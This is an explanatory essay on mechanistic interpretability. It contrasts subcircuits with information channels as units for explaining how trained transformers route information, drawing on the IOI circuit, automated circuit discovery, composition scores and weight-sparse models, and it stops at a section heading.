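# Subcircuits or information channels: which unit explains how trained networks route information

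## What is being explained, and the two candidate units

A trained neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the weights, and the intermediate values they produce, give rise to the network's behaviour. Any such explanation has to refer to parts of the network, and researchers use two kinds. A subcircuit is a set of components and connections that together compute a particular function. An information channel is whatever lets one part of the network pass a message to another. Both appear throughout the literature, often in the same paper, and it's easy to miss that they are different.

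A forum thread from February 2023 shows the confusion. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, John Wentworth (posting on LessWrong as johnswentworth, 2023) guessed that networks start training with very few information channels and have to build them. The commenter MadHatter asked how this fits with the lottery ticket hypothesis, on which training mostly uncovers a good subnetwork present from the start. Wentworth replied that people usually take the "tickets" to be subcircuits, "which are very different beasts from information channels". MadHatter then asked, "If an information channel isn't a subcircuit, then what is an information channel?", and added that this was probably where the two of them were stuck. The thread contains no reply from Wentworth to that question.

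His other comments explain that by information he meant mutual information, a statistical quantity, and he suggested correlations as a quick way to measure it. He also held that if the signals on many connections are highly correlated, there is really only one channel. MadHatter was thinking about wiring. In an untrained transformer, a small change to any internal value slightly changes everything downstream of it, so in MadHatter's view every possible channel is open, even if the signals on them point in similar directions on average. The two claims are compatible because they use "channel" for different things, which take some formal tools to define.

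### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, $d$ is 768. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds its output to the stream and overwrites nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

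$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of layer $k$'s attention block and of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Since the stream is a sum, one can split any component's input into the pieces that earlier components added. The field's terms for this come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A component "reads" the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding a vector back. Before each component reads the stream, a normalisation step is applied, which for a given input amounts to rescaling the whole stream by one number. This doesn't mix the pieces, but the number depends on everything in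 the stream, so the size of one component's contribution depends a little on all the others.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. The query-key part of a head compares the stream at the current position with the stream at each earlier position and gives each of those positions a weight. The output-value part determines what the head copies from there. With $A_{t,t'}$ for the weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$, the head adds

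$$\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, h_{t'}$$

to the stream at $t$. Here $W_V$ is the map that reads at the source and $W_O$ the map that writes at the destination. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with a thought experiment on models that have attention layers only. Run the model once and save all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. The second run is a linear function of the tokens, so everything nonlinear was in the choice of where to look.

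An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a second fixed vector, scaled by the output, to the stream. As a first approximation, attention routes information and MLPs transform it, a distinction Barez and colleagues also make.

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs can fill. A neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so its reading and writing each have rank one. A head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream. A component is unaffected by anything in the stream at right angles to the directions it reads, so many messages can share one stream.

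Neurons in different layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which they have to share because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below and the layers above each contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The leading guess is that networks manage this through superposition, which means they use many more directions than the stream has dimensions. Those directions are only nearly at right angles, so some crosstalk between them would be unavoidable.

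### Interventions and bits

Researchers mostly study what a component contributes by disrupting it. Ablation removes the component's output by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or replacing it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). In activation patching, which is less disruptive, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second run's output moves toward the first's. Both methods are causal tests, and their results depend on what replaces the original value.

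Mutual information is a different sort of measurement, since it involves no intervention at all. For a message $M$ and a signal $X$ it is

$$I(M;X)=\sum_{m,x} p(m,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(m,x)}{p(m)\,p(x)}$$

and it gives, in bits, how much knowing the signal reduces one's uncertainty about the message. If the message is a fair coin flip and the signal reveals it completely, that's one bit. If the two are independent, it's zero. The quantity makes sense only relative to a distribution of inputs, and no reversible scrambling of the signal can change it. Erik Jenner used the second property against Wentworth in the same thread. Take a network with random weights, layers of equal width and an invertible activation function. The whole network is then invertible with probability one, so its output has as much mutual information with its input as it possibly could, although the network has learned nothing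 and its output is gibberish. Jenner's conclusion was that what a random network lacks is information in an easily usable form, and Wentworth agreed that this was probably right for networks viewed in the simplest way.

### Subcircuits

A network can be represented as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow from each component that writes output to every later component that can read it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph $C$ of the full graph $G$, made up of components hypothesised to drive the model's behaviour on a task. The subgraph induces a function $f_C$, computed by running the components in $C$ and holding the rest at constants, usually zeros or averages. Researchers can therefore run a subcircuit on inputs and compare its outputs with those of the whole network. The closeness of the match is the subcircuit's faithfulness.

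The definition lets the investigator choose whether the nodes are whole layers, heads or single neurons, and two people who choose differently will get different subcircuits for the same behaviour without disagreeing about anything. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which uses "subcircuit" and "circuit" interchangeably, adds the requirement that the subgraph be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary. It also describes a "soft" version, in which every edge gets a real number instead of being in or out. A soft circuit has no boundary, so there is no longer a yes-or-no answer to whether a given component is part of it.

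Barez and colleagues separate two lines of work by what the subcircuit is supposed to explain. One looks for a set of heads or layers sufficient for a capability, which in practice means performance on a dataset of similar prompts. In the standard example, indirect object identification, about two dozen heads of GPT-2 small pick out "Mary" as the person to whom John gave a drink. The other line traces how the network arrived at its output on a single prompt, usually with learned features instead of heads as the nodes.

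In their definition, the edges of a circuit "represent information flow" between nodes. In a circuit diagram, then, a channel is just an edge, and so a very small subcircuit. This doesn't settle MadHatter's question, because the two terms describe different things, and knowing one doesn't give you the other. Calling something a subcircuit means saying what function its parts compute together, which can leave open which of a head's 64 dimensions carries the result onward. Calling something a channel means saying that a message can get, or does get, from one place to another. A good account of a channel can leave open how the sender computed the message and what the receiver does with it.

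### Three senses of "channel"

The word "channel" still has several uses. Elhage and colleagues call the entire residual stream a communication channel, meaning a medium that every layer shares. Three narrower senses matter more, and the two people in the 2023 thread used different ones.

A potential channel is a connection that the weights permit, because one component writes to directions that another reads. Multiply the writer's output matrix $W$ by the reader's input matrix $R$, and the product $RW$ is what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, a direct link between two components that may be many layers apart. The composition score condenses the link into one number between 0 and 1:

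$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the score from pairs of heads to every kind of writer and reader, and renames it the coupling coefficient. When two components each use a single direction, the coefficient is the absolute cosine of the angle between those directions. If the writer and reader are randomly oriented relative to each other, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$, which gives a baseline for measured scores.

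Heads complicate this because a head reads the stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, and an earlier head can feed any of the three. Changing the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while changing the values changes what it copies. In the latter case, Elhage and colleagues note that the two heads behave more like a single unit, a "virtual attention head". It's then rather a matter of taste whether to call them two components with a channel between them or one component.

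Computing $C$ takes no data, which is convenient with so many candidate connections. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 28,512 of them, counting each head's three inputs separately, and Wang counts about 630 million candidate pairs when neurons are included. The main limitation of using no data is that a high score shows only that a message could pass, not that one ever does.

Traffic is the signal that passes over a potential channel on a given input. Wang explicitly distinguishes the channels that weights permit from the traffic that a body of text produces. A strong potential channel can carry no traffic on a particular sentence because the writing neuron didn't fire or because the head attended somewhere else. Measuring traffic therefore requires running the network. Some work uses evidence from both the weights and running models. *Talking Heads* (2024), for example, uses the weights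 to find candidate signals between attention heads, in subspaces of one or two dimensions, and then intervenes on running models to check them.

Information flow, in the statistical sense, is the dependence between a named message and what a connection carries, over a distribution of inputs. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) defines it for both single edges and sets of edges. Its central requirement is that information flow about a message cannot vanish from the system at one moment and reappear later. The definition includes sets because edges can jointly carry a message that no single edge reveals. Suppose one edge carries a random bit and another carries the message, flipped whenever the random bit is 1. Neither edge on its own depends on the message, but the two together reveal it. Someone who checked one edge at a time would see the message disappear and then reappear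 where the edges meet.

Wentworth uses "channel" in this third sense, and his notion of parts follows from it. He defines a module as a piece of a system that interacts with the rest only through limited channels. MadHatter's channels were potential channels.

### One message in a stream of width 3

A toy case shows how these come apart. The residual stream has three dimensions. Component A writes $(2,0,0)$ when some fact about the input holds and writes nothing otherwise, and the fact holds on half of all inputs. Component B reads along $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, which has length 1. When the fact holds, B receives

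$$0.8\times 2+0.6\times 0+0\times 0=1.6$$

and otherwise it receives 0. The subcircuit is A, B and the connection between them. The potential channel has a composition score of 0.8, so $C^2$ is 0.64, against a chance average of one third in three dimensions. The traffic is 1.6 on some inputs and 0 on others. The information flow is one bit.

Mean ablation replaces A's output with its average, $(1,0,0)$, so B now receives 0.8 every time. There is still traffic, but it no longer varies with the fact, so the information flow is zero bits. The potential channel is as strong as before because ablation doesn't change the weights.

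Next, we can replace A with a different component that writes the same vector on the same inputs. For example, A may have recognised the fact from a single token, while the replacement works it out from two earlier heads. The subcircuit has changed because different parts now compute the function, possibly by a different method. The channel is the same because B still receives 1.6 along the same direction and the same one bit. (A catalogue that lists channels by their two endpoints, as Wang's map does, would have a new entry here with an identical score.) The explanation of B's input therefore still holds, but we need a new explanation of how the network computes the fact.

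The subcircuit can also stay the same while the coordinates of its message change. Suppose we rotate every read and write direction in the network together by a quarter turn around the third axis. A now writes $(0,2,0)$ and B reads along $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. B still receives 1.6, but the message travels along the second coordinate instead of the first. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating all the matrices that read from or write to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation also preserves the angle between the write and read directions and the composition score, which are facts about the network. The coordinates are arbitrary, so identifying a channel by them picks out something that could have been different without affecting the model's behaviour.

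The final case returns to the original directions and adds a component D, which writes $(0,1,0)$ on every input for reasons unrelated to B. When the fact holds, the stream contains $(2,1,0)$ and B receives $1.6+0.6=2.2$. The extra 0.6 is interference, which arises because D's direction isn't at right angles to the one B reads. B still receives one bit of information, since its input is now 2.2 or 0.6 instead of 1.6 or 0. But if B is a neuron that fires only above 2, it never fired without D and now fires whenever the fact holds.

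Whether D belongs to the subcircuit depends on how it is ablated. Zero ablation of D stops B from firing, which implies that D is part of the subcircuit. Mean ablation implies that it isn't, because D's output is constant and replacing it with its average changes nothing. In either case, D carries no information about the fact.

### What is in dispute

If A writes $(2,0,5)$ instead of $(2,0,0)$, B still receives 1.6 because it reads nothing along the third axis. But someone inspecting the stream can recover the fact more easily from the 5 than from anything B receives. Much of the evidence for channels shows that some piece of information can be recovered, and researchers disagree about how much we can infer from this about what the network uses.

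The trouble over D is a small example of another dispute, about whether existing methods find the only answer or just one of many. If two reasonable tests disagree about the members of a subcircuit in a network of three components, a real model may well have many subcircuits that pass the same test, and the directions of its channels may be no better determined. How literally one should take any particular diagram depends partly on how many other answers would fit as well.

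The third dispute, which started the 2023 thread, is about what training does. Training might select subcircuits already present at random initialisation, or it might build channels where hardly any information was getting through. These descriptions concern different units, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence against the other.

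## The case for subcircuits

People who explain networks by subcircuits treat a trained network rather like a program whose source code is missing. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to a 2020 research programme that described networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. On this view, explaining how a network routes information means naming the components involved and saying what each computes. It also means showing by experiment that these components are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the behaviour fails without them. The experiments matter because it's easy to tell a plausible but wrong story about a few attention heads.

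The smallest standard example of a subcircuit has only two attention heads. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a language model will usually continue with "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small attention-only models do this. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "ley" contains information about "Durs". In a later layer, an induction head uses that information in its keys, not its values, to attend from the second "Durs" to "ley", and then copies "ley" into the prediction.

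Induction heads don't depend on the meaning of the text, so researchers can test for them on nonsense. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on random sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. They measured how strongly each head attends from a token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A paper in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

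### From a behaviour to a set of heads

Wang and colleagues mainly studied a larger subcircuit, the one for indirect object identification (IOI), and their study became the template for much of the later work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that the IOI study shares with similar studies. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a number that measures it. They choose the nodes of the graph, then patch repeatedly and discard whatever does not matter.

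For IOI, the behaviour is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such prompts, the average difference was 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. Comparing two names is an easier test than requiring the right token to outscore every other token, which may explain the gap, though the prompts may also differ.

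Wang and colleagues also used contrasting prompts, which keep the sentence templates but have three unrelated names, so no name appears twice and there is no single right answer. Patching in a head's output from the contrasting prompt keeps what the two sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name was repeated.

Patching a head in this way measures its total effect, including effects that pass through later heads. To test a single edge, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. To measure the edge from a sending head $h$ to a receiver $r$:

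1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the contrasting prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with $h$ set to its contrasting output and every other head frozen at its original output. The change in $h$ can now reach $r$ directly or through MLPs, but not through another head. Record the input that $r$ would get.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the input to $r$, and let everything after $r$ respond normally.

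The drop in logit difference on the last run shows how much the behaviour depends on that edge. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the final scores directly, then for heads that affect the queries, keys or values of those heads.

### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* identifies a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (the conference abstract gives 28). This is 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at every token position. According to the paper, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

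The circuit starts at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position into the stream. Four induction heads, fed by two previous-token heads, reach the same result by attending to the token just after the first "John". Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer, whereas in the Dursley example that output is a prediction. A label given to a component in one task therefore may not describe its role in another.

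At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John", read the pointer there and write to the queries of three name-mover heads. The name movers copy whichever earlier name they attend to into the prediction. The inhibition signal turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

Two more heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues guess that these help keep the model from making confident mistakes. The remaining eight are backups, most of which do little until someone ablates the ordinary name movers.

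Attention patterns are not the only evidence for the labels. If name movers copy names, they should copy any name in any sentence. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied a head's output-value matrices to it, and converted the result into token scores. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched all four inhibition heads at once, and the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John".

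The account covers only attention. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $G$ be the whole network and $C$ the subcircuit. Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when the heads in $C$ run normally and every other head stays at its average over the contrasting prompts. The faithfulness test asks for a small value of

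$$|F(G)-F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the subcircuit recovers 87% of the full model's 3.56.

This test can't detect missing parts. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller subcircuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer of the others, and its gap was only 0.1, so the less complete explanation looks better on this measure. They illustrate the problem with a toy network that has two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A subcircuit containing just one chain would be perfectly faithful, even though it leaves out half of the explanation.

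Completeness therefore requires the subcircuit and the network to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of $C$, the quantity

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(G\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the components in $K$ have been ablated. In the toy case, let $C$ be the first chain and ablate all of it. The subcircuit then fails completely while the network carries on with the second chain, so the gap is large.

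There are too many subsets to check them all. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original behaviour. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation. The 26 heads therefore describe the intact model fairly well but poorly predict its behaviour after some ablations.

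Minimality rules out passengers. For every component $v$ in $C$, there should be some set $K$ of other components in $C$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. With both chains in the subcircuit, removing one link of the first chain changes nothing, but it is fatal if the second chain is already gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, in the sense that Wang and colleagues found a $K$ for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That's a low bar, and some of the heads only just clear it.

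### Automating the search

Tracing edges by hand takes a long time, so Conmy and colleagues automated that part of the workflow. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries deleting the incoming edges one at a time. Deleting an edge means that the receiver gets the value from the contrasting prompt along that edge. If $H$ is the graph so far and $H'$ is the same graph without the edge, the deletion becomes permanent when

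$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the pruned graph's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the user picks. A higher threshold gives a smaller subcircuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours for which earlier work had found a subcircuit. One was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with two digits above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, out of about 32,000. Human researchers had already identified all 68, and ACDC found all five types of component in their account.

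ACDC didn't always work so well. Its results depended heavily on the choice of contrasting data and, in one case, on the order in which it tried the edges. Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with the usual contrasting ones, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. This is a problem for anyone studying a new behaviour, because they have no known circuit to show which setting to trust.

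ACDC is also slow because every edge requires its own run of the network. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, replaces the separate experiments with one estimate from calculus. Let $a$ be the sender's output on the original prompt, $a'$ its output on the contrasting prompt, $x$ the receiver's input and $L$ the metric. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

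$$\Delta L\approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial x$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the receiver's input changes. Running the model once on each prompt and doing one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the numbers for every edge.

However, the formula assumes the network is linear, so its estimates can be wrong. Suppose component B from the width-3 example is a neuron that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. With D present, B receives 2.2 when the fact holds and outputs 0.2. If we patch A so that the fact no longer registers, B receives 0.6 and outputs 0, so the true change is 0.2. But the slope at 2.2 is 1 and the input changed by 1.6, so the formula estimates a change of 1.6, which is eight times too large. If we use the slope at 0.6 instead, the estimate is zero.

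Redundancy causes another problem because the method scores each edge in the intact network. If either of two chains is enough on its own, the slope along both can be close to zero, and the method may discard both. ACDC would delete the first chain and keep the second, which becomes essential once the first is gone. The resulting subcircuit would lack one of the chains but still perform the task.

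In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise earlier automated methods for relying on inefficient search or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem.

### Networks trained to have small subcircuits

All these methods are used on ordinary networks, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks that are easier to take apart. The models have roughly the design of GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allowed every weight to be nonzero at first, then gradually reduced the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight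 in 1,000 remained nonzero.

This changes what a subcircuit can be made of. Its nodes are single neurons, single dimensions inside an attention head, and reads and writes at single coordinates of the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. (Gao and colleagues call these coordinates "residual channels", yet another sense of "channel".) The coordinates aren't arbitrary, as they are in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

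The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they trained an on-off switch for every node, rewarding good performance and few active nodes, and fixed the switched-off nodes at their average value over the training data. On average, the sparse model's subcircuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicts text equally well. Learning the switches also produced much smaller subcircuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores.

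The clearest example is a subcircuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies that mark's type.

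The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's two internal dimensions have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues report that such subcircuits perform their tasks with everything else ablated, and that ablating only the subcircuit severely damages the model's performance. In the LessWrong post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) stresses that the subcircuits are "global rather than datapoint dependent", so one subcircuit covers a whole task instead of a single prompt.

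Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the subcircuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

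One way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their internal values. In an early trial, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a four-layer model and a very easy task.

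It's less clear that the small subcircuits are fully faithful, because a subcircuit can be small, readable and sufficient for a task without being what the intact model uses. Replacing the ablated parts with their averages is a gentle test. Causal scrubbing is a stricter one that allows any supposedly irrelevant value to be swapped for its value on another input, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their subcircuits don't fully pass it. In February 2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated their main results but presented evidence that the subcircuits don't reflect the model's "true computations".

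*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights rather than whole subcircuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, although the same weight can serve many subcircuits. But dense models may be less tangled than people assumed. Researchers often describe them with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's internal values as combinations of a few learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that ordinary MLP neurons give an equally sparse description, and traced subcircuits directly through them. If that result holds widely, researchers could get fairly small subcircuits without sparse training.

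### Predicting failures

The best argument for subcircuits is that knowing the algorithm lets researchers predict mistakes on inputs they haven't tried. The IOI circuit finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts where John then hands Mary a drink. GPT-2 small rated "John" more likely than the correct "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

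The circuit in one of the weight-sparse models leads to a less obvious prediction. The model's task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. The model should therefore make errors when unmatched brackets in an earlier comment raise the average or when a very long list dilutes it. Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures in the full, unpruned model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

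That prediction requires knowing that the head takes an average. Measuring how much information about nesting reaches the second head wouldn't reveal this, because a head that counted properly could deliver the same information on ordinary code.

Subcircuits are also the natural unit for asking what happens when part of a network is removed, since every edge in the diagram comes from an experiment that disrupted some part of it. The greedy tests on the IOI circuit show that answers based on the diagram can still be wrong when several parts are removed at once.

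### What passes along an edge

An edge in a subcircuit shows that disturbing one component changes what another does, but it doesn't show what information passed between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes ACDC as a method that removes unneeded "information flows", but for each edge ACDC computes only one number, the change in the model's predictions. The inhibition heads clearly affect the name movers, but the edge would look the same whether the signal was "avoid the name John" or "avoid the place where John first appeared".

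Defenders of subcircuits can answer that the right contrast identifies the message. Wang and colleagues built prompts that change one candidate message at a time. Replacing every name with a random one, in the same positions, preserves the information about position and destroys the information about the name. Swapping the two names in the first clause does the reverse, since John is still the subject but his first mention is now where Mary's was. They then patched the inhibition heads with their outputs on these prompts. The logit difference was 3.55 with no change, 2.45 with random names and −0.99 with the positions swapped. Across all six combinations, it was close to

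$$2.31\,s_{pos}+0.99\,s_{tok}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Both messages are real, and position counts for more than twice as much.

This experiment patched the heads' whole output, but the same contrasts can test any path. They also showed that the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving these heads the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the inhibition heads, while giving these heads a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much.

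The objection therefore shows that researchers must think of a candidate message and build prompts that vary it, not that subcircuit methods can't detect content. The methods miss anything that both prompts in a pair share. Gao and colleagues ran into this with a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differed between pairs but was the same within each pair, so activation patching missed the part of the subcircuit that copies the name.

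Even a successful contrast between prompts can't distinguish between properties of the message that change together in those prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of John, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged. But they say they have no complete answer, and their experiments don't identify the directions in the residual stream that carry the signal.

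## The case for channels

The IOI study showed that the inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about position, but it did not identify which directions of the residual stream carry that signal. On the channel view, finding those directions is the main task. All the components share one stream, so the architecture does little to determine which components influence which others. A later head responds to an earlier one only to the extent that it reads along directions the earlier one writes to. Explaining how a network routes information therefore means identifying which directions carry which messages, which components write and read them, and how much information those directions can hold.

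Wang compares the stream to a radio band, where a sender reaches any receiver tuned to its frequency. The comparison is useful because many receivers can share a frequency, and because a frequency can get crowded. A circuit diagram of boxes and arrows has no natural way to show either.

### Deriving the composition score

A writer with output matrix $W$ turns an internal signal $s$ into the stream vector $Ws$. A reader with input matrix $R$ then receives $RWs$, so the size of $RW$ measures how strongly the reader receives the signal. But $RW$ is also large when either component just has large weights. The composition score, $C=\lVert RW\rVert_F/(\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F)$, therefore divides by the size of each matrix.

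In the width-3 example, $W$ is the column $(2,0,0)$ and $R$ is the row $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$. Their product is 1.6 and their lengths are 2 and 1, so $C=1.6/(1\times 2)=0.8$ and $C^2=0.64$.

Heads write along many directions at once, and for them we need the singular value decomposition (SVD). It splits a matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, with a strength called the singular value. The pieces read along directions at right angles to one another, and the same goes for the directions they write. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, let $q_\ell$ be the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the two. Expanding $\lVert RW\rVert_F^2$ and dividing by the totals gives

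$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The shares on each side add up to 1, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the writer's strongest directions line up with the reader's strongest.

The chance level follows from this. The squared cosines between any direction in a $d$-dimensional stream and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras. If the direction is random, no axis is special, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$, and so does any weighted average of them. That is one third for the toy stream and 1/768 for GPT-2 small. The 0.64 for A and B is nearly twice the chance level, but this isn't impressive in three dimensions, where a fifth of random directions would match B's at least as well. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a typical size of about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.8 would not be due to chance.

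The score measures how selective a connection is, not how much information passes through it. If two heads each use 64 equally strong directions and all 64 match perfectly, $C^2$ is only 1/64. If a writer and a reader both use every direction of the stream equally, everything gets through, yet the score is exactly at chance. Wang defends this by arguing that such a pair shows no special alignment. That seems reasonable for finding dedicated connections, but a pair with a low score may still communicate heavily.

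### Three routes into a head

A later head's attention depends on the stream at two positions. Before scaling, the score that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is $h_t^\top W_{QK}h_{t'}$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Now split each stream vector into what one earlier head wrote, $w$, and everything else, $r$:

$$h_t^\top W_{QK}h_{t'}=r_t^\top W_{QK}r_{t'}+r_t^\top W_{QK}w_{t'}+w_t^\top W_{QK}r_{t'}+w_t^\top W_{QK}w_{t'}$$

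The earlier head has no part in the first term. In the second, it changes the key, which affects how strongly position $t'$ is attended to. In the third, it changes the query, which affects what position $t$ attends to. The last term requires a contribution to both the key and the query. Wang proves that this term's normalised score never exceeds the score of either one-sided route, so it doesn't count as a separate channel.

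The value route bypasses attention scores, and the later head copies what the earlier one wrote. The reading matrix for this route is $W_{OV}$, the product of the later head's output and value matrices. It is $W_{QK}$ for the key route and the transpose of $W_{QK}$ for the query route. The key route uses $W_{QK}$ instead of the key matrix alone because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention, so the score should ignore it.

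The IOI circuit contains an example of each route. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads, duplicate-token heads feed the values of inhibition heads, and inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers. *Talking Heads* uses these known connections to test whether the channels can be found from the weights of GPT-2 small.

### One signal among 64

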